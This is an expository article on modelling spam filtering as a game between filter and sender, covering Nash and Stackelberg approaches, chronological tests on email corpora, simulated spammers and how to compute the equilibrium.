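# Testing spam filters against simulated spammers when real ones may not play a Nash equilibrium

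## Spam filtering as a game between filter and sender

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that labels each email as spam or legitimate. Its builders usually train it rather than write its rules by hand. They label a sample of old emails, and a learning algorithm sets the filter's parameters, typically one numerical weight per word, so that spam gets a high total score and legitimate mail a low one. This works as long as future mail resembles the sample or, in statistical terms, the training and test data come from the same probability distribution.

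Spam breaks that assumption because its senders react to filters. A bulk sender writes a campaign template and passes it to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that turn it into individual messages. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) point out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that senders design these templates to score low with popular filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe spammers who inserted words typical of legitimate mail and broke up suspicious words with punctuation, and who switched to new tricks once filters caught these.

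Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, simulated an attack on a standard naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The attacker added a single "good" word, common in legitimate mail but rare in spam, to spam messages. Even this crude attack reduced accuracy from 0.886 to 0.761 and raised the share of spam that the filter missed from 19% to 50%. The 50% figure had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across 100 repetitions.

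A provider that installs a different filter will get different spam. Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, and some learning methods cope with that drift. Dalvi and colleagues argue that these methods are inadequate for spam filtering because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

### The two players

Brückner and colleagues model spam filtering as a game with two players. One of them, the learner, trains the filter and controls its weights, w. The filter turns an email x into a list of numbers φ(x), for instance a 1 for each word that occurs in the email and a 0 for each word that does not. It then multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and classifies the email as spam if the sum is positive.

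The data generator, or sender, controls the distribution of mail and can shift it between training and use. Nobody can write down the distribution of all email, so the model represents the shift by its effect on a sample. D is a set of emails before the sender alters them, and Ḋ is the same set afterward, with the class labels unchanged.

This sender is a composite of all senders, including legitimate ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) justifies this by noting that senders do not compete with one another in this setting. They all want their mail to arrive, and a blocked newsletter is a loss to its author just as blocked spam is to a spammer. He also treats each round as a separate game, because spammers typically rent a botnet and want each campaign to be profitable, and a provider cannot let its filter fail this month in order to do better later.

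Each player has a loss that depends on both players' moves. The learner's loss rises when it misclassifies mail and, in the full model, when its filter is overly complex. The sender's loss rises when the filter blocks its emails and when the sender alters them.

These aims conflict, but the game is not zero-sum, because one player's loss is not always the other's gain. Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* gives the example of a filter builder who minimises the error rate while a spammer maximises revenue. A spammer who garbles an advertisement until it gets past every filter has hurt the filter builder but has also lost the sale, so Dalvi and colleagues assume that no spammer will go that far. The players hardly disagree about legitimate mail, since both lose if the filter blocks it.

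### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A player's best response is the move that minimizes its cost, given the other player's move. In an invented example, the learner can choose an ordinary filter or a hardened one, and the sender can leave its mail unchanged or rewrite it. The hardened filter relies less on the few most telling words, so it does slightly worse on unaltered mail but much better on altered mail. The sender loses 6 to blocked messages under either filter if it leaves its mail unchanged. Rewriting reduces that loss to 2 against the ordinary filter and 4 against the hardened one, but adds a transformation cost of 1. Each cell lists the learner's cost first and the sender's second.

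| | Sender leaves mail unchanged | Sender rewrites mail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 1, 6 | 6, 3 |
| Hardened filter | 2, 6 | 3, 5 |

With an ordinary filter and unchanged mail (top left), the learner has no reason to switch, because hardening the filter would raise its cost from 1 to 2, but the sender can cut its cost from 6 to 3 by rewriting. Once the sender rewrites (top right), it has no reason to switch back, but the learner can cut its cost from 6 to 3 by hardening the filter. With a hardened filter and unchanged mail (bottom left), each player can lower its cost by 1, the learner by returning to the ordinary filter and the sender by rewriting. Only the combination of a hardened filter and rewritten mail (bottom right) is stable, because switching alone would raise the learner's cost from 3 to 6 and the sender's from 5 to 6.

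Such a pair of moves, from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone, is a Nash equilibrium. Each move in it is a best response to the other. Write θ₋₁ for the learner's cost and θ₊₁ for the sender's. A pair (w\*, Ḋ\*) is then an equilibrium if

θ₋₁(w\*, Ḋ\*) = min over w of θ₋₁(w, Ḋ\*), and
θ₊₁(w\*, Ḋ\*) = min over Ḋ of θ₊₁(w\*, Ḋ).

The learner in the example would much prefer the top left cell, where its cost is 1, but it cannot keep the sender there. In the real game, unlike in the table, both players choose from a continuum. The learner can set the weights to any values, and the sender can change the emails in any way.

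### Three assumptions about the sender

What the learner should do depends on what it believes about the sender, and the literature offers three main assumptions.

The most cautious assumption is that the sender will do whatever hurts the filter most. The learner then picks the filter whose worst outcome is least bad. This is the minimax strategy, the w that minimises the maximum of θ₋₁(w, Ḋ) over all possible Ḋ. It ignores the sender's own costs. Brückner and Scheffer consider it right against an opponent who wants to do damage, and usable when the learner knows nothing about the opponent's interests, because it still guarantees the lowest upper bound on the learner's costs.

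Under the Nash assumption, both players move simultaneously, so neither sees the other's choice, and each minimises its own cost function. Brückner illustrates this with outbound filtering, where a provider scans the mail its customers send. A spammer has to guess how the filter works before sending, because a wrong guess will probably get the account blocked, leaving little chance to try again.

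In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the learner commit first. A security firm that regularly releases a new filter for its customers' computers is in roughly this position, since senders can study each release until the next one appears. The learner again prepares for the worst case, but considers only the sender's best responses to w rather than every possible move.

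In the table, all three assumptions lead to the hardened filter. The worst outcome is 6 with the ordinary filter and 3 with the hardened one, so a minimax learner chooses the hardened filter. The Nash equilibrium also includes it. A sender who sees the filter first will rewrite the spam whichever filter is used, so a Stackelberg learner chooses the hardened filter too.

If the transformation cost rises from 1 to 5, rewriting costs the sender 7 against the ordinary filter and 9 against the hardened one. Unchanged mail still costs 6, so the sender leaves its mail unchanged whichever filter the learner chooses. The only Nash equilibrium is then the ordinary filter with unchanged mail, at a cost of 1 to the learner, and a Stackelberg learner's choice leads to the same outcome. A minimax learner still hardens its filter and incurs a cost of 2. This is the sense in which Brückner and colleagues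 call minimax overly pessimistic when the players' interests are not opposed. Hardening does help against a sender that rewrites its mail despite the higher cost, reducing the learner's cost from 6 to 3.

If the transformation cost is 3, rewriting lowers the sender's loss from 6 to 5 against the ordinary filter but raises it from 6 to 7 against the hardened one. So the sender rewrites, the learner hardens the filter, the sender stops rewriting, the learner returns to the ordinary filter, and the cycle repeats. The game therefore has no equilibrium unless the players may randomise, which Brückner and Scheffer exclude from their model. A Stackelberg learner avoids the cycle by committing to the hardened filter first. The sender then does not rewrite, and the learner's loss is 2, compared with 6 if it had committed to the ordinary filter.

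### When equilibrium play is rational

A game can also have several equilibria, which causes a different problem. If the learner plays its part of one equilibrium and the sender its part of another, the resulting combination may be arbitrarily expensive for both. Brückner and colleagues therefore argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if four conditions hold:

1. Both players act simultaneously.
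2. Both players fully know both cost functions and both action spaces (the sets of moves open to each player).
3. Both players act rationally, in the sense that each secures its own lowest possible cost.
4. A unique Nash equilibrium exists.

The fourth is a mathematical property of the game, and the modeller can ensure it holds by choosing suitable cost functions. The other three are claims about the people involved and what they know.

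### Scores and classifiers

Filters can be compared by their F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With spam as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged emails that are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that the filter flags. Suppose a test set holds 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, and a filter flags 190 emails, of which 180 are spam. Its precision is 180/190, or 0.947, its recall is 180/200, or 0.900, and its F-measure is 0.923.

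A filter that flagged all 400 emails would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.5 and an F-measure of 0.667, so only the upper third of the scale is useful on a balanced test set. The F-measure also weights a wrongly blocked legitimate email the same as a missed spam email, although providers usually regard the blocked email as much worse.

Five classifiers come up repeatedly in the experiments of Brückner and colleagues:

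- Logistic regression sets the weights with a smooth penalty that is large for confident mistakes and never quite reaches zero.
- The support vector machine (SVM) uses a penalty that drops to zero once an email lies on the right side of the boundary by a fixed margin.
- Invar-SVM is an SVM that prepares for the worst-case deletion of a limited number of words from each spam email, an approach that goes back to Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*.
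- Nash logistic regression is the learner's equilibrium move in a game where both players' losses take the logistic form.
- The Nash SVM is the learner's equilibrium move in the same game with a smoothed relative of the SVM's penalty.

Logistic regression and the SVM are ordinary classifiers, trained as if future mail will resemble past mail. Their parameters are written w, and those of the two Nash models are written ẇ.

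Brückner and colleagues used what they called a "semi-artificial setting" because they could not be certain that actual spam senders play a Nash equilibrium. In a semi-artificial evaluation, the emails are real, but a computed adversary, rather than an observed one, alters them.

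## What tests on real mail show, and why the sender is simulated

Large archives of dated email preserve years of spammers' reactions to filters. A chronological test uses this record by training a filter on the oldest mail and scoring it on later mail in order of arrival. A random split would put messages from the same campaign in both the training and the test data, so the filter would get credit for recognising campaigns it was trained on. Splitting by date removes most of that advantage.

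### The 2012 test

Brückner and colleagues ran a chronological test on four corpora. The counts of distinct terms leave out terms that occur only once.

| Corpus | Emails | Distinct terms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailinglist | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

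The ESP mail comes from an email service provider. Mailinglist combines messages from public IT mailing lists with spam collected by a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. Private holds the researchers' own mail, including newsletters, and TREC 2007 is a public benchmark from the US standards institute NIST. According to Brückner, spam makes up 65% to 77% of the mail, depending on the corpus. At those shares, a filter that flagged every email would have an F-measure between 0.79 and 0.87, so a given score on these corpora is less impressive than the same score on a balanced test set.

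For each corpus, the researchers set aside the 4,000 oldest emails for training and divided the rest into 20 successive blocks. They drew 20 samples from the training emails, each with 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, and trained every method on each sample, which gave 20 models per method. On each block, they averaged the F-measure over a method's 20 models. They counted one method as better than another if a paired t-test at the 5% level showed that the average difference between their models was too large to put down to chance.

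They also chose the models' settings using old mail. This matters as much as the split itself, because tuning a filter on later mail gives it information that no provider would have had at the time.

Four corpora with 20 blocks each make 80 comparisons for every pair of methods:

| Comparison | Significant wins | Significant losses | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression against logistic regression | 59 | 5 | 16 |
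| Nash SVM against SVM | 65 | 2 | 13 |
| Nash SVM against an SVM with the same smoothed penalty | 74 | 2 | 4 |
| Nash logistic regression against Invar-SVM | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Nash SVM against Invar-SVM | 57 | 3 | 20 |
| Nash SVM against Nash logistic regression | 30 | 22 | 28 |
| SVM against logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| SVM against Invar-SVM | 30 | 20 | 30 |

If two methods were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still show a significant difference in about four of 80 blocks. The Nash models lost to ordinary classifiers in roughly that many blocks and won in far more. The 59 wins are not independent confirmations, though, since neighbouring blocks probably share spam campaigns. The t-test also compares models trained on different samples of the same old mail, so a significant result shows that the lead does not depend on which sample was used, not that it would recur on other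 mail.

The smoothed SVM is a useful control because it has the same penalty for mistakes as the Nash SVM but no model of a sender. It did worse than the standard SVM in 53 blocks and better in none, so the Nash SVM's lead does not come from its penalty function. Logistic regression is the same kind of control for Nash logistic regression.

The results for Invar-SVM show that preparing for an adversary is not enough by itself. Invar-SVM guards against worst-case word deletion, yet it did slightly worse on later mail than the ordinary SVM, which has no such protection. Brückner and colleagues rank Invar-SVM higher in their text, but their own counts have the SVM ahead, with 30 wins and 20 losses.

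The Nash models had a smaller lead in some tests. On TREC 2007, which covers about three months, all methods performed similarly and the Nash SVM had only a slight advantage. The researchers explain that mail hardly changed in so short a time. On the ESP corpus, the lead shrank as they increased the number of training emails from 50 to 3,200. One of their two algorithms for finding the equilibrium also took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary classifier.

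The main comparison trained each model on 400 emails and never retrained it, so the filters were several years out of date by the last blocks of the Mailinglist corpus. A provider that has many labelled emails and retrains monthly might see a much smaller benefit, but its size can't be estimated from the win counts.

### What a win on archived mail leaves open

Spammers wrote the messages in these archives to get past the filters of their day, not the Nash models under test. A chronological test therefore changes the learner's move but keeps the sender's move fixed. A high score shows that the filter copes with mail aimed at other filters, but it does not show how senders would respond if a provider installed this one.

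The invented game from the previous section shows how misleading this can be. In the version where rewriting lowers the sender's payoff by 3, the sender gains from rewriting only against the ordinary filter. As long as providers use that filter, the archive fills up with rewritten mail, on which the hardened filter does better. A learner who wrongly believed that rewriting lowers the payoff by only 1 would compute the hardened filter as its Nash move, test it on the archive and find that it beat the ordinary filter.

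Yet this version has no equilibrium for the senders to play, and they go back to unaltered mail once the provider installs the hardened filter. The Nash model won even though the senders weren't playing a Nash equilibrium, so a win for the model doesn't prove that senders play one.

Results on real mail give a second reason to reject the inference, because models with incompatible assumptions about senders all do well. Brückner ran his Stackelberg models through the same chronological test. The best of them beat logistic regression in 68 blocks and lost in 5, and it beat the SVM in 63 and lost in 5. The Nash SVM beat logistic regression 71 to 2 and the SVM 65 to 2. The two kinds of model make different assumptions about whether senders see the filter before they move, yet they performed almost equally well. The ordinary SVM, which makes no assumption about senders, also beat logistic regression,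 40 to 2.

#### Regularisation as a rival explanation

A Nash model might also perform better simply because it relies less heavily on a few words. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduces that reliance too, so a heavily regularised filter loses less accuracy when those words disappear from spam, for whatever reason. Training on emails that a simulated sender has altered may have much the same effect.

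Tuning does not rule out this possibility. Brückner tuned each method separately, by cross-validation within its 400 training emails. Cross-validation finds the penalty that works best on old mail, but a heavier one might work better on mail from two years later. One could test this directly by training logistic regression with a range of heavier penalties and seeing whether any of them matched the Nash model on the later blocks.

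In one case the overlap between a game and a more familiar kind of training is exact. Brückner considers a Stackelberg game in which the sender's loss rises in proportion to an email's spam score and the learner uses the standard SVM penalty. With equal weights on all emails, the sender's best response lowers every score by the same amount,

κ = ‖w‖² / ρ₊₁,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared filter weights and ρ₊₁ is the weight of the transformation cost. To compensate, the learner requires spam to clear the decision boundary by 1 + κ and legitimate mail by only 1 − κ. This is an SVM with uneven margins, a known method that anyone can use without holding a view about spammers. Brückner tested this sender with a learner that uses the logistic penalty, and the resulting filter beat ordinary logistic regression in 54 blocks and lost in 7.

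The effect of training-set size fits the regularisation explanation, since regularisation usually matters less as data accumulate. The lead nearly vanished on TREC, where mail had little time to change. This suggests that the benefit depends on change over time and is not a general improvement in training. But a heavier penalty might also help only when mail changes, so the TREC result could fit the regularisation explanation too.

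#### Drift, and how spam moved over ten quarters

Mail changes when spammers switch products or mailing lists move to new topics. In a corpus assembled from several sources, a change in any one source also alters the mix. An archive combines the effects of all these changes, so the tester cannot tell from a score how much of the change was a response to filters. All four corpora also end long before spammers could use language models to write their text.

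In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) tracked how spam and legitimate mail changed from January 2001 to July 2003. They reduced the mail's vocabulary of about 250,000 words to 20 numerical features, each a weighted combination of words. For each of ten quarters, they calculated the average of every feature separately for spam and for legitimate mail. In the feature they plot, spam moved almost steadily towards legitimate mail, which stayed "essentially constant". They report that the other 19 features behaved similarly.

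This is evidence against drift in legitimate mail as the explanation for the Nash models' lead, at least in one corpus. Colbaugh and colleagues used a collection of about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006 that draws on the same spam trap as the Mailinglist corpus, so the two are probably the same or nearly so. The movement is also in the direction one would expect from senders trying to evade filters.

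It is much weaker evidence about how senders choose their moves. An average over thousands of words does not show which words changed or why. Spam would also look more like ordinary mail if spammers switched from selling products with a distinctive vocabulary to selling products without one. And a spammer who copied whatever had worked for a competitor would move in the same direction as one who calculated an optimal response.

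Colbaugh and colleagues also built a filter from a zero-sum game that penalizes large alterations. They trained it once, on the 1,000 oldest spam and 1,000 oldest legitimate emails, and applied it to the next four years of mail. Its accuracy barely fell, while that of a naive Bayes filter dropped substantially. Yet another assumption about senders therefore succeeded, probably on the same mail. This result is weaker evidence for the game's value than Brückner's comparisons are, because the two filters differ in their learning method as well as in whether they model an attacker.

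### What a simulated sender makes possible

A simulation isolates the effect of the sender's changes, which an archive mixes with other influences. The tester scores the same filter on the original emails, D, and on the altered ones, Ḋ. Both sets have the same topics, products and labels, so any difference in the score comes from the alteration. The tester knows exactly what the sender changed and can switch the change off or penalize it more heavily. The tester can also aim the attack at the filter under test, even if nobody has ever deployed that filter.

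However, a simulation's result applies only to the sender that someone programmed. The tester has to supply that sender's costs, which are hard to observe. Brückner and colleagues, for example, could not estimate the weight of the transformation cost from recent mail.

In principle, a provider can also deploy the filter and watch what happens, or pay people to try to get spam past it. The four options differ as follows.

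| Method | What it can establish | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Archived mail | Whether the filter copes with changes that really occurred | Labelling; senders were answering other filters |
| Live deployment | How real senders respond to this filter | Customers bear the errors; no view of the mail that another filter would have attracted |
| Human testers | Whether people can beat the filter, and with which tricks | Wages and small samples; testers' incentives differ from spammers' |
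| Simulated sender | How much a specified alteration harms the filter | Computing time; the assumed sender may be wrong |

Archived mail already exists, but someone still has to label it. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes repeatedly gathering and labelling new data as expensive, and proposes a filter that detects when its performance declines and retrains without manual work. An archive also cannot contain tricks that spammers adopted after it was collected.

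Real spammers respond to the filter being tested only if it is deployed live. Even then, the provider cannot see what mail would have arrived under the old filter. Dividing customers between two filters does not fully solve this, because a spammer is likely to send the same template to both groups, and a trick developed against one filter then also reaches the other. Few people outside a mail provider can run such a trial. Brückner's comparisons of the Nash models use stored mail, although he had unusually good access. The hosting company STRATO financed his doctoral research, and he worked with its developers while implementing his algorithms.

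Human testers can find tricks that no formula includes, such as moving the advertisement into an image. But a trick that works for a tester may not be worthwhile for a spammer, who loses sales if the text becomes unreadable. A tester loses nothing unless the exercise penalizes unreadable text. Testers also need time to rewrite each message, whereas a program can alter hundreds of emails and repeat the experiment with fresh samples.

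The drawback of that speed is that a program may produce alterations no sender could use. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem for malware in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*. An image remains valid if an attacker changes the colour of a pixel, but a program may crash or behave differently if the attacker changes an instruction. Alterations are less likely to ruin spam than software, since a clumsy sentence can still sell something. But a simulated sender that works on word lists can add and remove words without checking whether the result makes sense, and only the transformation cost limits its changes.

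### Earlier simulated spammers

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues tested filters on real emails, using a simulated spammer that computed how to alter its spam. One of their corpora, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer earned 20 units for each message that got through. In the simplest scenario, it could add words and lost one unit for each, so it would add up to 20 per message. It chose the words that did most to make a message look legitimate to a naive Bayes filter.

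The naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues designed with this attacker in mind, missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, which kept the message closer to its original meaning, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter 164. (These figures are for a setting in which blocking a legitimate email costs ten times as much as missing a spam message.)

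The second filter had a considerable advantage in this test because it was given the attacker's costs and method of choosing words, while the simulated spammer acted as if it still faced naive Bayes. The results show how well a filter can do when its model of the sender is exactly right, but not how well it does when that model is wrong. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and modelled one who has to learn about it first.

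Dalvi and colleagues decided against using a Nash equilibrium because it was difficult to compute and because they thought it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the opponent plays optimally. Instead, they had the spammer and the filter take turns responding to each other's latest move. In the word-adding scenario, the players never settled on fixed strategies. The spammer added words that looked legitimate until they became so common in spam that the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped those words, the filter came to treat them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the cycle repeated.

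They also tried to isolate drift by training their filters on Ling-Spam and testing them on a different corpus. The filters performed only slightly worse than when they were trained on the second corpus. This is some evidence that they were not tied to one collection, but switching corpora only crudely approximates how mail changes over time.

In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton asked where such a contest would end. In their game, the adversary moves first by transforming the "bad" items, and the filter then chooses its best response. This reverses the order in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game. Kantarcioglu and colleagues searched for the equilibrium with simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution.

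Kantarcioglu and colleagues ran their experiments on six artificial attributes drawn from bell-shaped distributions, with no real email. The adversary gained 1 unit for each item that passed the filter, minus a penalty for the distance the item had been moved. When both kinds of misclassification were weighted equally, the adversary's average gain was 0.193 without any transformation. At equilibrium it rose to 0.495 with no distance penalty, but only to 0.204 with a penalty of 0.2 per unit of distance. Even a moderate penalty thus removed nearly all the benefit of adapting in these experiments, so the choice of penalty is a central issue for any simulated sender.

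Brückner questions the order of moves in such games. If the filter's builder moves second, the altered mail has already arrived and the builder can train on it, even without labels. The builder then has to adapt to a known shift in the data rather than anticipate an opponent.

In their semi-artificial test of 2012, Brückner and colleagues combined real emails, as in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, with an equilibrium move by the sender, as in those of Kantarcioglu and colleagues, and had both players move at once. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had reported how naive Bayes performed on unaltered spam but not how their adversary-aware filter did, so readers cannot tell how much its precautions hurt performance when nobody attacks. Brückner and colleagues filled this gap by scoring both kinds of filter against both a passive and an active sender.

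## Computing the simulated sender's move

To simulate an active sender, a tester writes down both players' cost functions and searches for the Nash equilibrium, which consists of the filter's weights ẇ and the altered emails Ḋ. In the semi-artificial test, the learner and the sender each run this search on their own sample of 400 emails.

### The two cost functions

In Nash logistic regression, Brückner and colleagues give the learner the cost

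θ₋₁(w, Ḋ) = Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ wᵀẋᵢ)) + ρ₋₁ · ½‖w‖²

and the sender the cost

θ₊₁(w, Ḋ) = Σᵢ c₊₁,ᵢ log(1 + exp(wᵀẋᵢ)) + ρ₊₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The sample holds n emails. The list of numbers xᵢ represents email i before the sender alters it, and ẋᵢ represents it afterwards. The label yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The altered email's spam score is wᵀẋᵢ.

The logarithms are smooth substitutes for an error count. A plain count jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so a solver has no slope to follow. With the logarithm, and before weighting, an email with a score of 3 adds 3.05 to the sender's loss, a score of 0 adds 0.69, and a score of −3 adds 0.05.

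The learner's loss depends on an email's true label, but the sender's does not. The sender represents legitimate senders as well as spammers, so it incurs a loss for any email with a high spam score. The two players therefore have exactly the same loss on legitimate mail, but their losses move in opposite directions on spam.

The factors c₋₁,ᵢ and c₊₁,ᵢ set how much email i matters to each player. They are positive, and each player's factors add up to 1. A provider could use them to make blocking an invoice count for more than letting an advertisement through. Brückner and colleagues had no information about such differences and set every factor to 1/n.

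The term with ‖w‖² is the usual penalty on large weights, and ρ₋₁ controls its strength. The last term in the sender's cost is the transformation cost, the average squared distance between the original and the altered emails. In Brückner's geometric description, all altered versions at the same distance from the original have the same transformation cost, whatever the direction. Deleting the advertised product's name therefore has the same transformation cost as deleting "the".

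Because the distance is squared, small changes also carry almost no penalty, so the sender always gains from some small alteration, however large ρ₊₁ is. In the invented game with the payoff table, by contrast, rewriting carried a fixed penalty, and the sender left its mail alone if that penalty was too high.

Setting the slope of the sender's cost to zero gives its best response to a given filter. With equal factors of 1/n, it is

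ẋᵢ = xᵢ − (1/ρ₊₁) σ(wᵀẋᵢ) w,

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The sender shifts every email in the same direction, directly against the filter's weights, and only the length of the shift varies. The score falls by κσ(wᵀẋᵢ), where κ = ‖w‖²/ρ₊₁ is the constant reduction that the previous section derived for a sender with a linear loss.

For example, if κ is 2, the score of a spam email falls from 3 to about 1.40, while the score of a legitimate email falls only from −3 to about −3.09. The legitimate email changes little because it was already getting through and its sender had little to gain.

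### When the game has one equilibrium

Playing an equilibrium is rational only if, among other conditions, the game has exactly one. Brückner and colleagues prove that Nash logistic regression does if

ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ ≥ n · c₋₁ᵀc₊₁,

where c₋₁ᵀc₊₁ is the sum, over all emails, of the product of the two players' factors. With equal factors, this sum is n · (1/n²) = 1/n, and the condition becomes ρ₋₁ ≥ 1/ρ₊₁. The cheaper it is for the sender to alter its mail, the more heavily the learner has to penalise large weights. If both players care mainly about the same few emails, the sum grows and the bound becomes harder to meet.

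The regularisation terms make each player's cost function curve upwards in that player's own move, so each player has a single best response to anything the other does. If that best response shifts a lot relative to the curvature when the other player moves, the game can still have more than one Nash equilibrium. Raising ρ₋₁ or ρ₊₁ enough rules this out by adding curvature.

The general theorem behind the condition also requires convex, twice differentiable losses with the same second derivative for both players. Logistic losses meet this requirement because log(1 + eᶻ) and log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) differ by z, whose second derivative is zero. The Nash SVM's smoothed penalty meets it too, and its bound is the same except that the product must strictly exceed the right-hand side.

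Legitimate mail determines how strict the bound is. The proof adds the slopes of the two players' losses. On spam, the slopes partly cancel and their sum stays between −1 and 1, but on legitimate mail they have the same sign and their sum can approach 2. Multiple equilibria are therefore a risk on legitimate mail, where the players' interests coincide.

#### The error in the 2009 proof

Brückner and Scheffer had published a theorem with weaker conditions in 2009. It guaranteed a unique equilibrium for any strictly convex regularisers, however weak, if both losses were convex and smooth and one rose with the score while the other fell. In a preprint of their later article, Brückner and colleagues report that Christian Kanzow, who became a co-author, found a flaw in the proof in 2010.

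The proof split a matrix of second derivatives into two parts and showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts. It then concluded that the whole matrix had the property needed for uniqueness. That does not follow. Take the matrices

A = [1 4; 0 1] and B = [1 0; 4 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. Both eigenvalues of A are 1, and so are both eigenvalues of B. But A + B = [2 4; 4 2] has the eigenvalues 6 and −2.

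The repaired theorem no longer requires the losses to move in opposite directions, a condition the 2012 game would fail on legitimate mail, but it does require equal curvature and sufficient regularisation. A tester therefore needs to check the chosen values of ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁, whereas any positive values would have sufficed under the 2009 theorem.

### Two ways to find the equilibrium

The ESP corpus has about half a million distinct terms, so the sender would have to choose about 217 million numbers for its 400 emails. Brückner and colleagues reduce this number with kernel principal component analysis, which describes each email by at most 400 coordinates while preserving the geometric relations among the 400 sampled emails. The sender then chooses 160,000 numbers and the learner 400. As a result, the sender can only use words that occur somewhere in its sample.

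Their first algorithm, inexact line search, moves both players towards their best responses:

1. Choose any starting weights for the filter and leave the emails unaltered.
2. Find the learner's best response to the current emails and the sender's best response to the current filter.
3. Add up what the players would save if each switched to its best response while the other stayed put. This total, based on what mathematicians call the Nikaido–Isoda function, is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.
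4. Move both players towards their best responses. If the full step does not reduce the total enough, cut it to a fifth and try again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the moves practically stop changing.

Step 4 guards against endless cycling, which Dalvi and colleagues observed in their experiments. The algorithm typically needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving several optimisation problems.

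The alternative, extragradient descent, avoids those problems by using slopes only:

1. Start as before.
2. Calculate how each player's cost changes with that player's own move, and take a trial step downhill for both.
3. Shorten the trial step until its direction still leads downhill at the point it reaches.
4. Calculate the slopes again at the trial point.
5. Go back to the starting point and take the real step using the new slopes.
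6. Repeat from step 2 until the moves practically stop changing.

The trial step matters because each player's slope depends on where the other player is. If both simply followed their current slopes, they could circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Each round takes little computation, but the algorithm often needs several thousand rounds, and Brückner and colleagues could not establish which of the two algorithms is faster overall.

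A tester can easily check the result of any solver by holding the filter fixed and computing the sender's best response from scratch, then holding the emails fixed and doing the same for the learner. If neither player can do better by changing its move, the filter and emails form an equilibrium, though there may be others.

### A worked example with one feature

The smallest useful game has two emails and one feature. The feature's value is x₁ = +1 for the spam email and x₂ = −1 for the legitimate one. All the factors are ½, and ρ₋₁ = ρ₊₁ = 1, so their product ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ is 1 and just meets the bound.

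Setting the slopes of both costs to zero gives the equilibrium conditions

ẋᵢ = xᵢ − wσ(wẋᵢ) for each email, and
w = ½ẋ₁σ(−wẋ₁) − ½ẋ₂σ(wẋ₂).

The solution is approximately w = 0.389, ẋ₁ = 0.776 and ẋ₂ = −1.152. To check it, first calculate the two scores, wẋ₁ = 0.302 and wẋ₂ = −0.448. Substituting them gives

ẋ₁ = 1 − 0.389 × 0.575 = 0.776,
ẋ₂ = −1 − 0.389 × 0.390 = −1.152,
w = ½ × 0.776 × 0.4251 + ½ × 1.152 × 0.3898 = 0.1649 + 0.2245 = 0.3894.

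An ordinary classifier trained on the unaltered emails satisfies w = σ(−w), which gives w = 0.401. Starting from this classifier, the sender and learner can also reach the equilibrium by taking turns. The sender's best response to w = 0.401 is to move the emails to 0.769 and −1.155. The learner's best response to those emails is w = 0.389, and the sender's next response moves the emails to their equilibrium values.

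The spam email's score drops from 0.389 to 0.302, but the filter still blocks it. The sender alters it because the smooth loss decreases with the score even when the email doesn't get through. The sender also moves the legitimate email further from the boundary, which benefits both players. The sender's total cost falls from 0.712 to 0.693, including a transformation cost of 0.018.

With a single feature, the Nash filter and the ordinary filter classify every email identically. The learner can only lower its one weight, so both filters block any email whose feature value is positive. When the features are thousands of words, the learner can also shift weight from one word to another, and the two filters can disagree about an email only if it does.

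### Choosing the transformation cost

The weak step in this procedure is choosing ρ₊₁. This parameter controls how much the simulated sender changes its emails, and its value can't be determined directly from the training data.

Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from recent mail. They drew training samples of 400 emails from the oldest 2,000 in each corpus and held out 400 of the next 2,000, assuming that senders had begun to adapt by then. They then trained Nash models with many combinations of ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁ and compared their performance on the held-out emails and on all later mail.

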